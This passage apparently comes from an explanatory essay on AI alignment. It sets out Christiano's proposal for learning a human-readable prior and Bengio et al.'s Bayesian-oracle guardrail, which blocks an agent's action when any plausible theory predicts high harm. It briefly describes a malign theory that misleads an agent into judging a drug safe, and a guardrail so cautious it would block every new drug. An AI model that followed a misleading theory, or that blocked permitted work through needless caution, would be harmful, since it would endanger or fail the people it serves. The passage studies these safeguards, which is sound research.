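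He proposes writing down the assumptions that guide extrapolation, in a form people can read and judge. Let Z be a text of background facts and rules of thumb. Suppose we have labelled examples (x_i, y_i) and want to label new cases of a different kind.

1. People rate how plausible various texts are, and a network learns to predict their ratings. This gives an estimate of Prior(Z).
2. People read a text, assume that it is true, and use it to label some examples. A second network learns to predict these labels, which gives an estimate of P(y | x, Z).
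3. A search finds the text Z* with the highest value of log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y_i | x_i, Z).
4. People use Z* to label a random sample of the new cases, and a third network learns to imitate them on the rest.

The sum in the third step is Bayes's theorem in logarithms, so Z* is the text that people would find most probable if they could study all the data. People use Z* to extrapolate from the old cases to the new ones, so no network has to. The last network only predicts answers for cases from the same source as its training sample.

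For example, suppose that most huskies in a set of training photographs are standing in snow. One text describes how to identify huskies by their ears and eyes, and another by looking for snow. People give each correct label a probability of 0.99 when they follow the first text and 0.992 when they follow the second. After 1,000 photographs, the evidence favours the snow text by about 7.5 to 1. If people think the text about ears and eyes is 1,000 times as plausible to begin with, it remains far more probable, and it will also work on photographs taken in summer. But after 10,000 photographs, the evidence favours the snow text by more than 500 million to 1, which outweighs the human prior. A better text might mention both cues and include a warning that snow is unreliable, but a person or the search would have to find it.

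The procedure also relies on networks in every step, so it may inherit the prior it was meant to replace. The first network learns from ratings of texts that people have read, but the search then looks for the text with the highest predicted score. That text may be unlike the ones people rated, and its high score may be the network's mistake. Having people check Z* would help if it were a few pages long, but to perform as well as an ordinary network it may have to contain far more knowledge than anyone could read. Christiano suggested that another network could answer questions about a very large Z, or explain it piece by piece. He later moved away from this idea and came to think that Z would have to reflect the structure of the ordinary network. People would then have to interpret that network, which is the difficulty the proposal was meant to avoid.

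Beth Barnes, who also worked on the proposal, said in an interview that they had a direction that seemed right but no version in mind that seemed likely to work. Even a perfect version would guarantee only that a system extrapolates as well-informed people would. This would deal with grue, since people give it very little weight, but people can also be wrong about unfamiliar cases.

### Bounding harm with a posterior

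*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) suggests guarding against harm under every rule that remains plausible instead of trying to select the right one. Before an agent acts, a separate system considers the theories that still have a reasonable posterior probability and blocks the action if any of them predicts too high a risk of harm.

The guarantee depends on the true theory staying on the list. Suppose the true theory μ has prior weight w, and let ξ be the mixture of all the theories. After observations x, the posterior probability of μ is

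w × μ(x) / ξ(x)

If μ is true, the ratio ξ(x)/μ(x) starts at 1 and its expected value never rises. The chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δw, and

true risk of harm ≤ highest risk under any theory with posterior probability of at least δw

This does not require the data to come from one fixed source. If w is 1/1,000 and δ is 1/100, the system has to consider every theory with a posterior probability of at least 1/100,000.

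In Christiano's example of a malign program, the agent gave a probability of 10/11 to a theory that wrongly predicted a drug was safe. Suppose the honest theory has the remaining 1/11 and predicts a 90% risk of serious harm, while the malign theory predicts zero risk. The weighted average is only about 8%, and an agent relying on that average might approve the drug. The guardrail uses the higher figure, 90%, and blocks the approval.

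This caution can make the system too restrictive. It will block every new drug if a theory with a posterior probability of 1/50,000 predicts that all new drugs are deadly. The problem gets worse with larger classes of theories. Under a universal prior, a true theory with a complexity of 100 bits has a weight of about 10^−30, so the system would have to consider theories with a posterior probability as low as 10^−32, and almost any action would look dangerous under at least one of them.

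The bound also assumes realisability, meaning that the true theory is among those considered. If it is not, it has zero posterior probability and cannot stay above the threshold, and all the theories considered may agree that a dangerous action is safe. Someone must know a lower limit for w and define harm in terms that every theory can predict. For a realistic problem, a neural network would probably have to estimate the posterior and search for the most worrying theory. The bound does not cover mistakes in that search, and whether the network finds the right theory in an unfamiliar situation depends on how it generalises.
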